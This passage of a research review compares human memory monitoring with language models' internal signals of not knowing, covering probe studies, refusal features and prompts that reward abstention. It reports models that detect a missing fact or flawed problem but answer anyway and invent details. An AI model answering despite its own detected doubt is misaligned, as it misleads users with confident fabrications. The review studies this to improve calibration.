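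Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997), in *Remembering words not presented in lists*, compared a general request for accuracy with a specific warning. They told one group nothing about the illusion, urged a second to keep all false recognitions to a minimum, and explained to a third how the lists might mislead them. The third group wrongly recognized fewer of the missing words than the other two, though still many. General caution was not enough to produce that reduction, because people needed to know which of their memories to distrust.

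Even a specific warning may work without improving anyone's monitoring. Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001), in *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts*, gave some people the warning before they studied the lists and others afterwards. The early warning reduced false recognition considerably. The late warning also reduced it when none of the lists included their linking word, but made little difference when half of them did.

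The likely reason is that people in the easier version could follow a rule. Someone who knows that the linking word is never on the list can work out that a list was about sleep and reject "sleep" without trying to remember whether she heard it. When the linking word is on the list half the time, that rule fails and she has to remember. A warning before the lists can help her do so, because she can listen for the linking word and notice whether it is there, but a warning afterwards comes too late to add that information.

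Psychologists disagree about how much of the illusion comes from memory. Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, used signal detection theory to argue that most of it comes from people demanding less evidence for a word that fits the list. If so, the right instruction should remove most of the errors. Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *False alarms about false memories*, replied that the illusion remains strong even when people know all about it and are asked to apply a very strict criterion. They also pointed out that some experimental changes have opposite effects on true and false memories.

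The signal-detection calculation can't settle this alone. If the missing word feels more familiar than other unheard words, people will accept it more often without lowering their threshold, and the calculation can give the same result as if they had lowered it. Warning experiments help because they try to move the threshold on purpose. In *Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory*, forewarned people answered more conservatively overall, but the illusion was no smaller. *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm* (Miller, Guerin and Wolford, 2011) reopened the question, noting that critics had used the apparent failure of warnings as strong evidence against its side. A review of the method, *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, concludes that warnings before study reduce the illusion without eliminating it. Strategy may therefore have some influence,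 but a stricter threshold can't be the whole remedy.

Warnings work much better when people get another chance to check. Watson, McDermott and Balota (2004), in *Attempting to avoid false memories in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott paradigm*, had young and old adults study and recall the same 60 words five times, and warned half of each group in advance. The warned young adults had almost stopped recalling the missing words by the second round. Presumably they listened for the words they suspected and noticed that those words weren't there. The warning also helped the older adults in the first round, but they made no further progress in the other four. So the same warning and chances to check can have different effects, depending on what people are able to do with them.

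### Good judgement, poor control

The people in these experiments mostly acted on their confidence, which misled them. People can also judge their memory correctly and then not act on that judgement. *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism* (Maras, Norris and Brewer, 2020) describes a study by Cherkaoui and Gilbert that tested whether people remember to carry out their intentions. The autistic participants did worse than the others and predicted that they would, so their monitoring was accurate, but they didn't set themselves any more reminders to compensate.

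This failure was nearly absent among Koriat and Goldsmith's students, whose decisions to answer followed their confidence very closely. Evidence from autistic people is mixed, and some of it doesn't separate control from monitoring. In an experiment by Grainger and others, children gained a point for each right answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and could delete answers at the end. Autistic children's confidence differed less between the answers they kept and those they deleted than other children's did, which suggests weaker control. But their confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were right. Sawyer and others found no overall difference between autistic and non-autistic adults in monitoring or control. Even so, when the adults had to recognize emotions from faces, 40 percent of the autistic participants withheld no answers, compared with 13.5 percent of the others. Those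 who withheld none were mainly people who had also monitored poorly.

Maras and colleagues separated the two more successfully. They showed 30 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults a 36-second video of a staged bank robbery and asked 20 questions, such as how many witnesses were present or what colour someone was wearing. Everyone answered the questions three times and rated their confidence each time. In the first round they could be as precise or as vague as they liked. In the second they gave both a precise answer, such as "3", and a broad one, such as "between 2 and 4". In the third they had to choose one of those two answers, and the researchers told them to put accuracy ahead of detail and pick the broad answer unless they were certain of the precise one. About half of each group answered an experimenter in person, and the rest answered online.

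The two groups were equally accurate and equally good at judging their answers. Without the accuracy instruction, both preferred precise answers even though this made them less accurate. The instruction improved both groups' choices, but they still gave precise answers often enough to hurt their accuracy. So people who could tell which answers were doubtful submitted some of them even when explicitly asked not to.

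The groups differed only in control, and only when an experimenter asked the questions. The autistic participants were then worse at choosing which answer to report, although they judged their answers just as well. Online, the difference disappeared. Maras and colleagues had expected something like this, because the social demands of a face-to-face interview can hinder autistic people, while other people may take more care in front of an experimenter to avoid embarrassment. Each combination of group and setting had only 15 to 18 people, so the difference needs replication. But it suggests that the link between judging and reporting depends partly on the situation, and that an interviewer might strengthen it without changing the witness's memory.

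The study is less informative about the effect of the instruction itself. The accuracy round always came last, after people had already worked out a broad answer to every question, and no group did that round without the instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having a safer answer ready to choose rather than from the instruction, though that would still be useful for interviewers to know.

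### When an accuracy request helps people

A person needs a signal of which of her answers are likely to be wrong. Whether she has one depends as much on the questions as on her, since the same students who screened their answers well on ordinary questions did so poorly on deceptive ones. Asking for accuracy can't supply the missing signal, but a warning sometimes can, by identifying what to distrust.

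She also needs access to that signal when she reports. The learners who ignored the delay before their test did know about forgetting, since people could describe its effects accurately when asked directly. In that case, a more specific question may help more than a general appeal to be careful. An interviewer could ask how long ago the event took place and how much people usually remember after that long, and only then ask the witness how sure she is.

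Her threshold must be free to move. A polite request from a teacher is unlikely to raise it in an exam with no penalty for errors. Other demands can lower it. Koriat and Helstrup cite a study in which people penalized for slow responses retrieved answers faster but made more mistakes. An instruction to be accurate competes with everything else the person thinks the situation requires, including the wish to sound informative that made both groups of witnesses too precise.

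Finally, a witness needs permission to withhold an answer, or at least to make it vaguer. Maras and colleagues did not allow their witnesses to say "I don't know", so the most cautious response was a broad answer. If someone didn't remember how many witnesses were in the bank and doubted even her range, she still had to submit one of her two answers and could record her doubt only in the confidence rating.

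## Signals of knowing and not knowing inside language models

A person who confidently gives a wrong answer may have had no sign that it was wrong, or may have ignored one. Psychologists have to infer which from the person's ratings and decisions. With a language model, researchers can also look for the sign directly in the model's activations.

### Building a probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, put questions from ten datasets to four small open models from the Mistral and Llama families. They labelled each reply right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and left out refusals. Each model needed its own labels, since another model may get different questions right. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the model's activations at a chosen layer and token. They used a second batch of questions to choose the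 best layer and a third, unseen batch to measure the classifier's AUROC.

How well a probe predicts whether an answer is correct depends heavily on which token it reads. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model might reply that it "is Hartford, an iconic city", and a probe could read the activations at the end of the question, at "Hartford" or at the end of the reply. Orgad and colleagues tried all three with a chat-trained Mistral model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the end of the reply. At the end of the question, the model hasn't written anything yet, so a probe can only pick up whether the model is likely to answer correctly. At the answer, it can also pick up something about that particular answer.

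A probe's score means little without a comparison to simpler methods. On the same questions, the lowest token probability within the answer gave an AUROC of 0.75, and asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.74. So the model's outputs revealed a good deal about whether its answers were correct, but the probe found additional information.

Researchers also have to rule out shortcuts that a probe could use. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's program will work before the model starts writing it, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, presumably because longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks. To keep the probe from relying on length, the researchers first removed the part of the activations that length could predict.

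The hardest test for a probe is a new topic, because a probe trained only on trivia might learn to recognize obscure trivia questions, which wouldn't help with arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues tested their probes on datasets they hadn't trained them on. Most scored better than chance, although the scoring counted a probe that was reliably backwards as a success. But they rarely beat the token probabilities, which need no training. The probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of truth instead of one general signal.

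### Early evidence that models can predict their own errors

Two years earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had trained Anthropic models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question from the model and labeled the question once per answer. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an output to the model and trained it to predict these labels from the question alone. The training adjusted the whole model and not just the added output, so this was not quite a probe. The result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that the prediction could be read from the model before this training.

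The table shows the AUROC of these predictions for a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The word problems were new to the model in both columns.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
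| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia helped with every other task, though only slightly with three of them. The predictions also adjusted sensibly to new information. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18 percent chance of answering correctly. When they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt, the prediction rose to 78 percent, although the model had trained only on questions without articles.

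A model could predict its own success well just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions were at least partly about the model itself. But success isn't quite the same as knowledge, because a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.

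In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models passages and questions about them, including some questions that the passages didn't answer. The models usually made up an answer to those. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to detect the unanswerable questions from the last layer's activations at the first token of the reply, using 800 training examples per dataset. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions that a classifier catches with the share of flagged questions that are actually unanswerable. The classifiers scored between 75 and 90 out of 100 on all three datasets. Classifiers that used the model's first layer, which represents each token without its context, scored below 50.

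In the Natural Questions dataset, 69 percent of the test questions were unanswerable, so a classifier that called every question unanswerable would score 82. The probes scored only slightly better, at 86 or 87. The evidence from the SQuAD dataset is much stronger. Half of its questions were unanswerable, so the same classifier would score 67, while the probes scored 83 to 90.

The models were far better at recognizing unanswerable questions when the prompt mentioned that a question might have no answer. On SQuAD, this hint raised the F1 score of one model's own replies from 46 to 92, while a probe of its activations stayed at about 90. So the information was already in the activations, and the hint mainly changed how readily the model declined to answer. But this task tests reading, and a model that can tell when a passage lacks an answer may still be poor at detecting that it never learned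 a fact.

Orgad and colleagues came closer to that second problem. They had the chat-trained Mistral model answer each question 30 times, then let the probe choose the answer it rated most likely to be right. Accuracy rose on all three tasks. In some categories where the model had shown no preference for the right answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. One of these categories was made up of questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A majority vote can't get those right, so part of the gain comes from how the researchers sorted the questions. Even so, the model had produced the right answer at least once, and its activations helped identify it.

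### Familiar names and refusal by default

A probe's score doesn't explain where the signal comes from. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one source is whether the model recognizes the person or thing a question is about. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a type of word.

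Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, one feature was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. The first is active for LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the second for the invented player Wilson Brown and "Turquoise Submarine".

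When the researchers turned up the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model refused almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce this feature, it refused much less often. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

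The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained to hold conversations or decline questions. Their features still controlled refusals in the chat model. So chat training probably linked refusal to an existing ability to recognize names.

A base model may have an internal signal that it doesn't know something but no way to express it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was 2.4 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. But the model used phrases such as "I don't know" at a rate of 3.5 percent for unfamiliar questions and 8.3 percent for familiar ones. In the old texts, ministers often profess ignorance out of politeness and then give a detailed answer, and the model had apparently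 learned this convention. The difference in rates comes from repeated measurements of a single training run, so it is only suggestive.

Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to answer by default, because features that represent being unable to answer are active unless features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it responds with an apology that it can't find a definitive record of such a sports figure. Artificially activating the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin makes the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

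This arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features that suppress refusal, and reducing their activation enough made the model decline. It declined without any intervention when the question was about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. The birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai may have the same cause, since its training data probably included his name in many papers but not his date of birth. Confirming that would require examining the model's activations.

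The account is incomplete even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, so other parts of the model must also affect the decision. But the error about Karpathy shows that familiarity is a weak guide to whether the model knows an answer. People also rely on familiarity to judge whether they know something, and it misleads them in similar ways.

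### Recall or truth?

If familiarity is the main thing that probes detect, they should miss errors about familiar subjects. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, turn this into an objection to the whole line of research. Models learn which things tend to appear together in text, and they use these associations to produce false answers as well as true ones. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may write that he was born there instead of in Honolulu. According to Cheang and colleagues, the activations mainly reflect that the model is recalling something it learned, whether or not the answer is true. (People can fall for the same association. The paper's example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.)

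To test this, the researchers gave a Llama model and a Mistral model 12,293 incomplete sentences about people and things in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the subject of the sentence. Models use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning that the model had used something it had learned about the subject. If the change was smaller, they called it an unassociated hallucination. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston might still say that she was born in Portland. The Llama model gave 3,506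 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well five methods could distinguish each type of error from correct answers. The table shows the AUROC for each method, and the first three methods are probes.

| What the method uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
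| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every method detected unassociated hallucinations well. For associated hallucinations, the best probe reached only 0.69, and the answer's probability was no better than chance.

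When a model produces a fact, its early layers gather information about the subject at the position of the name. Attention in the middle layers then carries that information to the end of the sentence, and the later layers turn it into an answer. Associated hallucinations go through the same steps as correct answers, and about as strongly. In an unassociated hallucination, very little information about the subject reaches the end of the sentence. The activations there are similar across these errors, which makes them easy for a probe to recognize. The model also spreads its probability over many possible answers, so the error can be detected from the output probabilities too.

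Associated hallucinations resemble people's mistakes on deceptive questions, where "Sydney" comes to mind for much the same reason that a right answer normally would.

Associated hallucinations, which are hard to detect, are more common for well-known subjects. Among the Llama model's answers about the least popular subjects, 94 percent were unassociated hallucinations and 1 percent were associated ones. For the most popular subjects, the figures were 34 and 14 percent. The associated kind therefore rose from about 1 percent of all errors to 29 percent. A detector tested mainly on obscure facts could seem much more reliable than it would be for questions about famous people.

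The overlap also makes it hard to teach a model when to refuse. Cheang and colleagues trained the Llama model to refuse questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, and it then refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind. But it refused only 28 percent of questions that had led to associated hallucinations and about 30 percent of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals didn't separate the two groups. Training it directly on associated hallucinations raised the refusal rate for them to only 33 percent.

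Part of this result follows from the definitions. Right answers tend to depend strongly on the subject, and Cheang and colleagues counted an error as an associated hallucination only if it did too, so the two were bound to look alike in some respects. They acknowledge this about attention, which they used to sort the errors. But they also disrupted the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, and found that both sets of activations mattered about as much for associated hallucinations as for right answers, which the sorting doesn't guarantee.

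Orgad and colleagues report evidence for and against the objection. They trained probes to recognize different kinds of error, and the errors a model made consistently were among the hardest to identify, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. Questions to which a model gave many different answers were much easier to identify, at 0.84 to 0.90. This supports the objection, since a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has probably learned a false association. But in the experiment where the probe chose among 30 answers, all of them were answers to the same question, so familiarity with the subject can't explain how the probe told them apart. Activations therefore probably carry some information about whether a particular answer is right, but familiarity and recall seem to account for much of what probes detect.

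### Detecting a flaw and answering anyway

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often detect that a question lacks essential information but answer it anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models maths problems with deliberate flaws, such as a missing number. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem did not give enough information, but the models did so for only 17 to 54 percent of the flawed problems.

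Some models failed by inventing the missing information. One added a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. Others failed by continuing until they ran out of space. One of these, given an expression with an undefined operation to evaluate, wrote that the problem might lack sufficient information but kept trying to guess the operation.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at several points and asked for an answer, to find out how much the models had detected. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it could correctly reply "I don't know" when interrupted. When asked, the models could also usually explain why a problem was unanswerable. Both results may overstate what the models had detected, because repeated interruptions give them several chances to abstain and asking for an explanation reveals that the problem has a flaw.

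A probe on the activations provides better evidence because it gives the models no hints. Its accuracy at separating answerable from unanswerable problems rose as the reasoning went on, and exceeded 80 percent by the end for most of the models. Liu and colleagues then built a system that monitors the activations for signs of a flawed problem and encourages the model to abstain when it detects them. For the model that had abstained least, this raised abstention from 17 to 61 percent, while accuracy on sound problems fell by only about one percentage point. The activations therefore contained a useful signal that the model had mostly not used, much like the witnesses who submitted precise answers they doubted.

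More recent models have the same problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of questions with missing information, although they did very well on questions they could solve. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, made models detect missing information and abstain more often, but they still detected it more often than they abstained.

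Training models to reason may be part of the problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a wider gap between success at answering and success at abstaining in reasoning models than in comparable chat models, and attributed it to reasoning training. The reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, so their failures to abstain didn't come from reasoning too briefly.

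Long reasoning also makes a model's success harder to predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict success from activations recorded before the model began to write. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76. The paper concludes that the signal was still there, but in a form that a linear probe can't fully capture. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information.

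### A readable signal may go unused

A good score doesn't prove that the model uses the information either, and some of the signal seems to fade before it reaches the output. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they could answer a question accurately and measured the probability of "Yes" without training a probe. They also computed this probability from earlier layers and tokens, as if the model had stopped there. For a Llama model on maths problems, the probability predicted success best at an earlier layer and token, and became less informative after that. The method was only modestly accurate on a smaller model, with an AUROC of about 0.65 for trivia.

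To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to remove or change it. Slobodkin and colleagues erased the information that a linear probe could use to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The model's F1 score for recognizing unanswerable questions then fell from 50 to 31. This suggests that the model had been using the signal, though the erasure also did some general damage, lowering the share of exactly correct answers on answerable questions from 87 to 82 percent.

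Turning a feature up can show that it causes refusals, but the feature may have much less influence at its normal strength. Ferrando and colleagues had to add a vector about twice as large as the activations themselves, and the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku also needed unusually strong changes. When Ferrando and colleagues instead prevented Gemma from producing the "unknown" feature, refusals fell sharply. This experiment is more convincing because it removed something the model normally has.

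These experiments tested signals that affect whether a model declines to answer. There is less evidence that models use their internal information about which of several answers is right. When Orgad and colleagues' probe picked a right answer that Mistral rarely gave, it used information that was present in the activations but had too little influence on what the model usually wrote.

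## How accuracy instructions change what models answer

Anyone who uses a language model can change its prompt, though most users can't read its activations. To tell whether an accuracy instruction improves a model's answers or only makes it decline more questions, researchers need to see the answers it withheld as well as the ones it gave.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a test much like Koriat and Goldsmith's, but in the opposite order. A model first answers each question or says "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it must then give its best guess. Every question therefore has a candidate answer, which is right or wrong, and a decision to give or withhold it.

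The error capture rate is the share of wrong candidates that the model withheld, and correct-answer retention is the share of right candidates that it gave. A single score combines them:

*J* = error capture + correct-answer retention − 1.

In Higham's signal-detection terms, *J* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A model that gives all its right answers and withholds all its wrong ones has a *J* of 1. A model that declines every question withholds its right answers along with its wrong ones, so its *J* is 0. Answering everything or declining at random also gives a *J* of 0.

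### What happened to a thousand questions

Zong and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. In the simplest prompt, they just asked for an answer. In another, they added that if the model truly didn't know, it should first say "I don't know". In the I-CALM prompt, they told the model it would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", asked for a confidence between 0 and 1, and listed five principles, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence".

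The published rates convert to these counts for every 1,000 questions:

| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | No instruction | "I don't know" instruction | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 453 | 226 | 364 |
| Wrong answers given | 517 | 64 | 200 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 27 | 453 | 350 |
| Right answers withheld | 3 | 257 | 86 |
| Accuracy of answers given | 46.7% | 78.0% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy with forced guesses included | 45.6% | 48.3% | 45.0% |
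| *J* | 0.044 | 0.345 | 0.444 |

The "I don't know" instruction removed seven out of eight wrong answers and raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 47 to 78 percent, but it also halved the number of right answers. With the forced guesses included, accuracy stayed between 45 and 48 percent under all three prompts, so the instructions hardly changed how many questions the model could get right.

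The model wrote each guess in the same reply as its "I don't know", so it could decline a question and still answer it. That may have made it readier to decline than it would be in ordinary use. (There is also some doubt about which model this was, since the paper's appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the identifier "openai/gpt-5.5".)

The best prompt depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. If a wrong answer loses one point and an abstention scores zero, the "I don't know" instruction scores 162 points per 1,000 questions and I-CALM scores 164, while the prompt with no instruction scores −64. If a wrong answer loses three points, the "I don't know" instruction still scores 34, but I-CALM scores −236. *J* is higher for I-CALM because it gives equal weight to a percentage point of captured errors and a percentage point of retained right answers.

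Under its own announced points, I-CALM does worse than declining every question. With 0.4 points for each abstention, the model earned 338 points per 1,000 questions under I-CALM, while declining every question would have earned 400. Its decisions under the plain "I don't know" instruction, which didn't mention points, would have earned 446. The announced points make answering worthwhile only when confidence is above 0.7, but fewer than 65 percent of the answers the model gave under I-CALM were right.

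### The same sentence in different models

The "I don't know" instruction affected other models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, still answered 70 percent of the questions, compared with 29 percent for GPT-5 mini. Meta's Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2 percent. The phrase "truly don't know" doesn't specify how unsure a model must be before it declines to answer, and Llama declined so often that the instruction was useless.

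How well a model screens its answers also depends on the questions. Zong and colleagues repeated the test on SimpleQA-Verified, a much harder set on which GPT-5 mini got only 13 percent right with no instruction. When told to say "I don't know", it declined 84 percent of the questions, but 82 percent of the answers it still gave were wrong. Under I-CALM it declined about a quarter of the questions, and the accuracy of the rest didn't improve. The model could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well on PopQA but hardly at all on SimpleQA-Verified, and neither prompt changed that.

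Errors about famous subjects can be harder to screen out than errors about obscure ones. Under I-CALM, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o mini withheld 72 percent of its errors about rarely viewed Wikipedia subjects, but only 58 percent of its errors about popular ones. It kept 85 percent of its right answers about the rarely viewed subjects and 81 percent about the popular ones. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors about well-known subjects more often resemble real recall. GPT-5 mini didn't show this pattern and mostly became more cautious about rare facts.

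### Which part of the prompt did most

Zong and colleagues removed one part of the I-CALM prompt at a time and tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA again:

| | Questions answered | Share of answers that were wrong | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without the points | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the confidence request | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

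Removing the points led to the most errors, about 330 per 1,000 questions instead of 200. Removing the confidence request lowered *J* the most, because the model declined to answer three quarters of the questions. Zong and colleagues conclude that stating a confidence helps the model avoid declining too often. It may also let the model express doubt by giving an answer with low confidence where it would otherwise have said "I don't know".

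A higher *J* doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because *J* also depends on the threshold. In the example of 100 answers, the person with informative confidence has a *J* of 0.32 if she answers when her confidence is above 0.2, and 0.48 if she answers when it is above 0.4, with the same confidence ratings. Higham's *d′* is less affected by such shifts. Zong and colleagues built up GPT-5 mini's prompt in steps, starting with a confidence request and points for right and wrong answers, then adding a reward for abstaining, then the principles. *J* rose from 0.21 to 0.38 to 0.44 as the model declined more questions. But *d′*, calculated from the same rates, went from 1.12 to 1.23 to 1.22, so the model did not get much better at choosing which questions to decline.

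The evidence for the other models is more favourable. Gemini answered about 70 percent of the questions under both the "I don't know" instruction and I-CALM, but its *J* was 0.31 with the instruction and 0.38 with I-CALM. A stricter threshold for answering can't explain the difference, because Gemini answered about the same share of questions each time, so I-CALM's longer prompt seems to have helped it choose which questions to answer.

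Zong and colleagues also compared I-CALM with an external rule that keeps the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. They report that *J* was 28.7 percent higher on average with I-CALM. Most of that gain comes from Llama, whose *J* was 78 percent higher, while GPT-5 mini's was 8 percent lower. Llama's forced accuracy also fell from about 31 percent with no instruction to 27 percent under I-CALM. If Llama responds "I don't know" and then guesses less accurately than it could, some questions it could have answered correctly count as correct abstentions, which inflates *J*.

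GPT-5 mini responded only crudely to the announced points. With a penalty of 1 point for errors, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 points raises the best confidence threshold for answering from 0.6 to 0.9. But under the full prompt, the model answered 59 percent of the questions with the lower reward and 60 percent with the higher one.

The same thing happened with more extreme values, apparently tested without the principles. When the penalty rose from 1 to 100 points, the best threshold rose from 0.7 to above 0.99, but the model still answered 69 percent of the questions and got more than 40 percent of those wrong. (The paper's table of extreme payoffs lists a coverage of 56 percent for the smaller penalty, but its other figures and the appendix imply 69 percent.) A reward of 40 points for abstaining had more effect. The model should then never answer, since a right answer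 earns only 1 point, but the published rates imply that it still answered about 43 percent of the questions.

The model became more cautious when the prompt offered a reward for abstaining, but it didn't work out how confident it should be before answering, given that reward. Koriat and Goldsmith's students also set their confidence thresholds imperfectly, but a tenfold penalty moved them most of the way to the best threshold.

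### Stated penalties and frontier models

GPT-5 mini is a small model, and a stronger one might follow a scoring rule more closely. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then among the strongest models. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and compared the plain questions with open rubrics, their term for prompts that include the scoring rule.

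The rules corresponded to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points per error. Kalai and colleagues expressed the penalties as partial credit for abstaining. For example, a penalty of 3 gives the same incentive as 75 percent credit for "I don't know". When there was no penalty, they asked for a best guess.

The table shows the average score per question, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. "Unstated" means the researchers applied the scoring rule without telling the model about it.

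| | No penalty, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when they were told about the penalty of 1. Only Claude Opus 4.5 gained much from being asked to guess. With no rule in the prompt, it had declined about a third of the questions, while the others had answered nearly all of them.

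With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated stakes rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question. Those scores mean that fewer than 75 percent of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90 percent at a penalty of 9. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right or answered despite their doubts. The experiment didn't record their confidence, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

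Kalai and colleagues also tried a consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a stated penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. (With no penalty, where abstaining is pointless, the model instead picked the better of its two answers.)

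The check gives the model new evidence, because a model that has firmly stored a fact should give the same answer twice. DeepSeek-V3 instead gave three different birthdays for Kalai. For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check alone worked better than the instruction alone. At a penalty of 1, they scored 0.52 and 0.28 with the check, compared with 0.46 and 0.18 with the instruction. The two approaches worked about equally well for the other two models.

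An instruction can also lower the threshold for answering. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63 percent of the SimpleQA questions and got 16 percent right and 21 percent wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it declined fewer than 2 percent and got 22 percent right and 77 percent wrong. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so the model had mostly been declining questions it would have gotten wrong.

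In Zong and colleagues' test on SimpleQA-Verified, by contrast, GPT-5 mini answered every question when it had no accuracy instruction. They had set its reasoning to the minimum and told it to begin every reply with "Answer:". Either choice could explain the difference. If the format was responsible, an instruction that seems unrelated to accuracy can have the same effect as telling the model to guess.

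Other researchers have found that stated penalties hardly changed how often models abstained. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. At high penalties the models lost many points, although using their own stated confidence to decide when to abstain would have avoided much of the loss.

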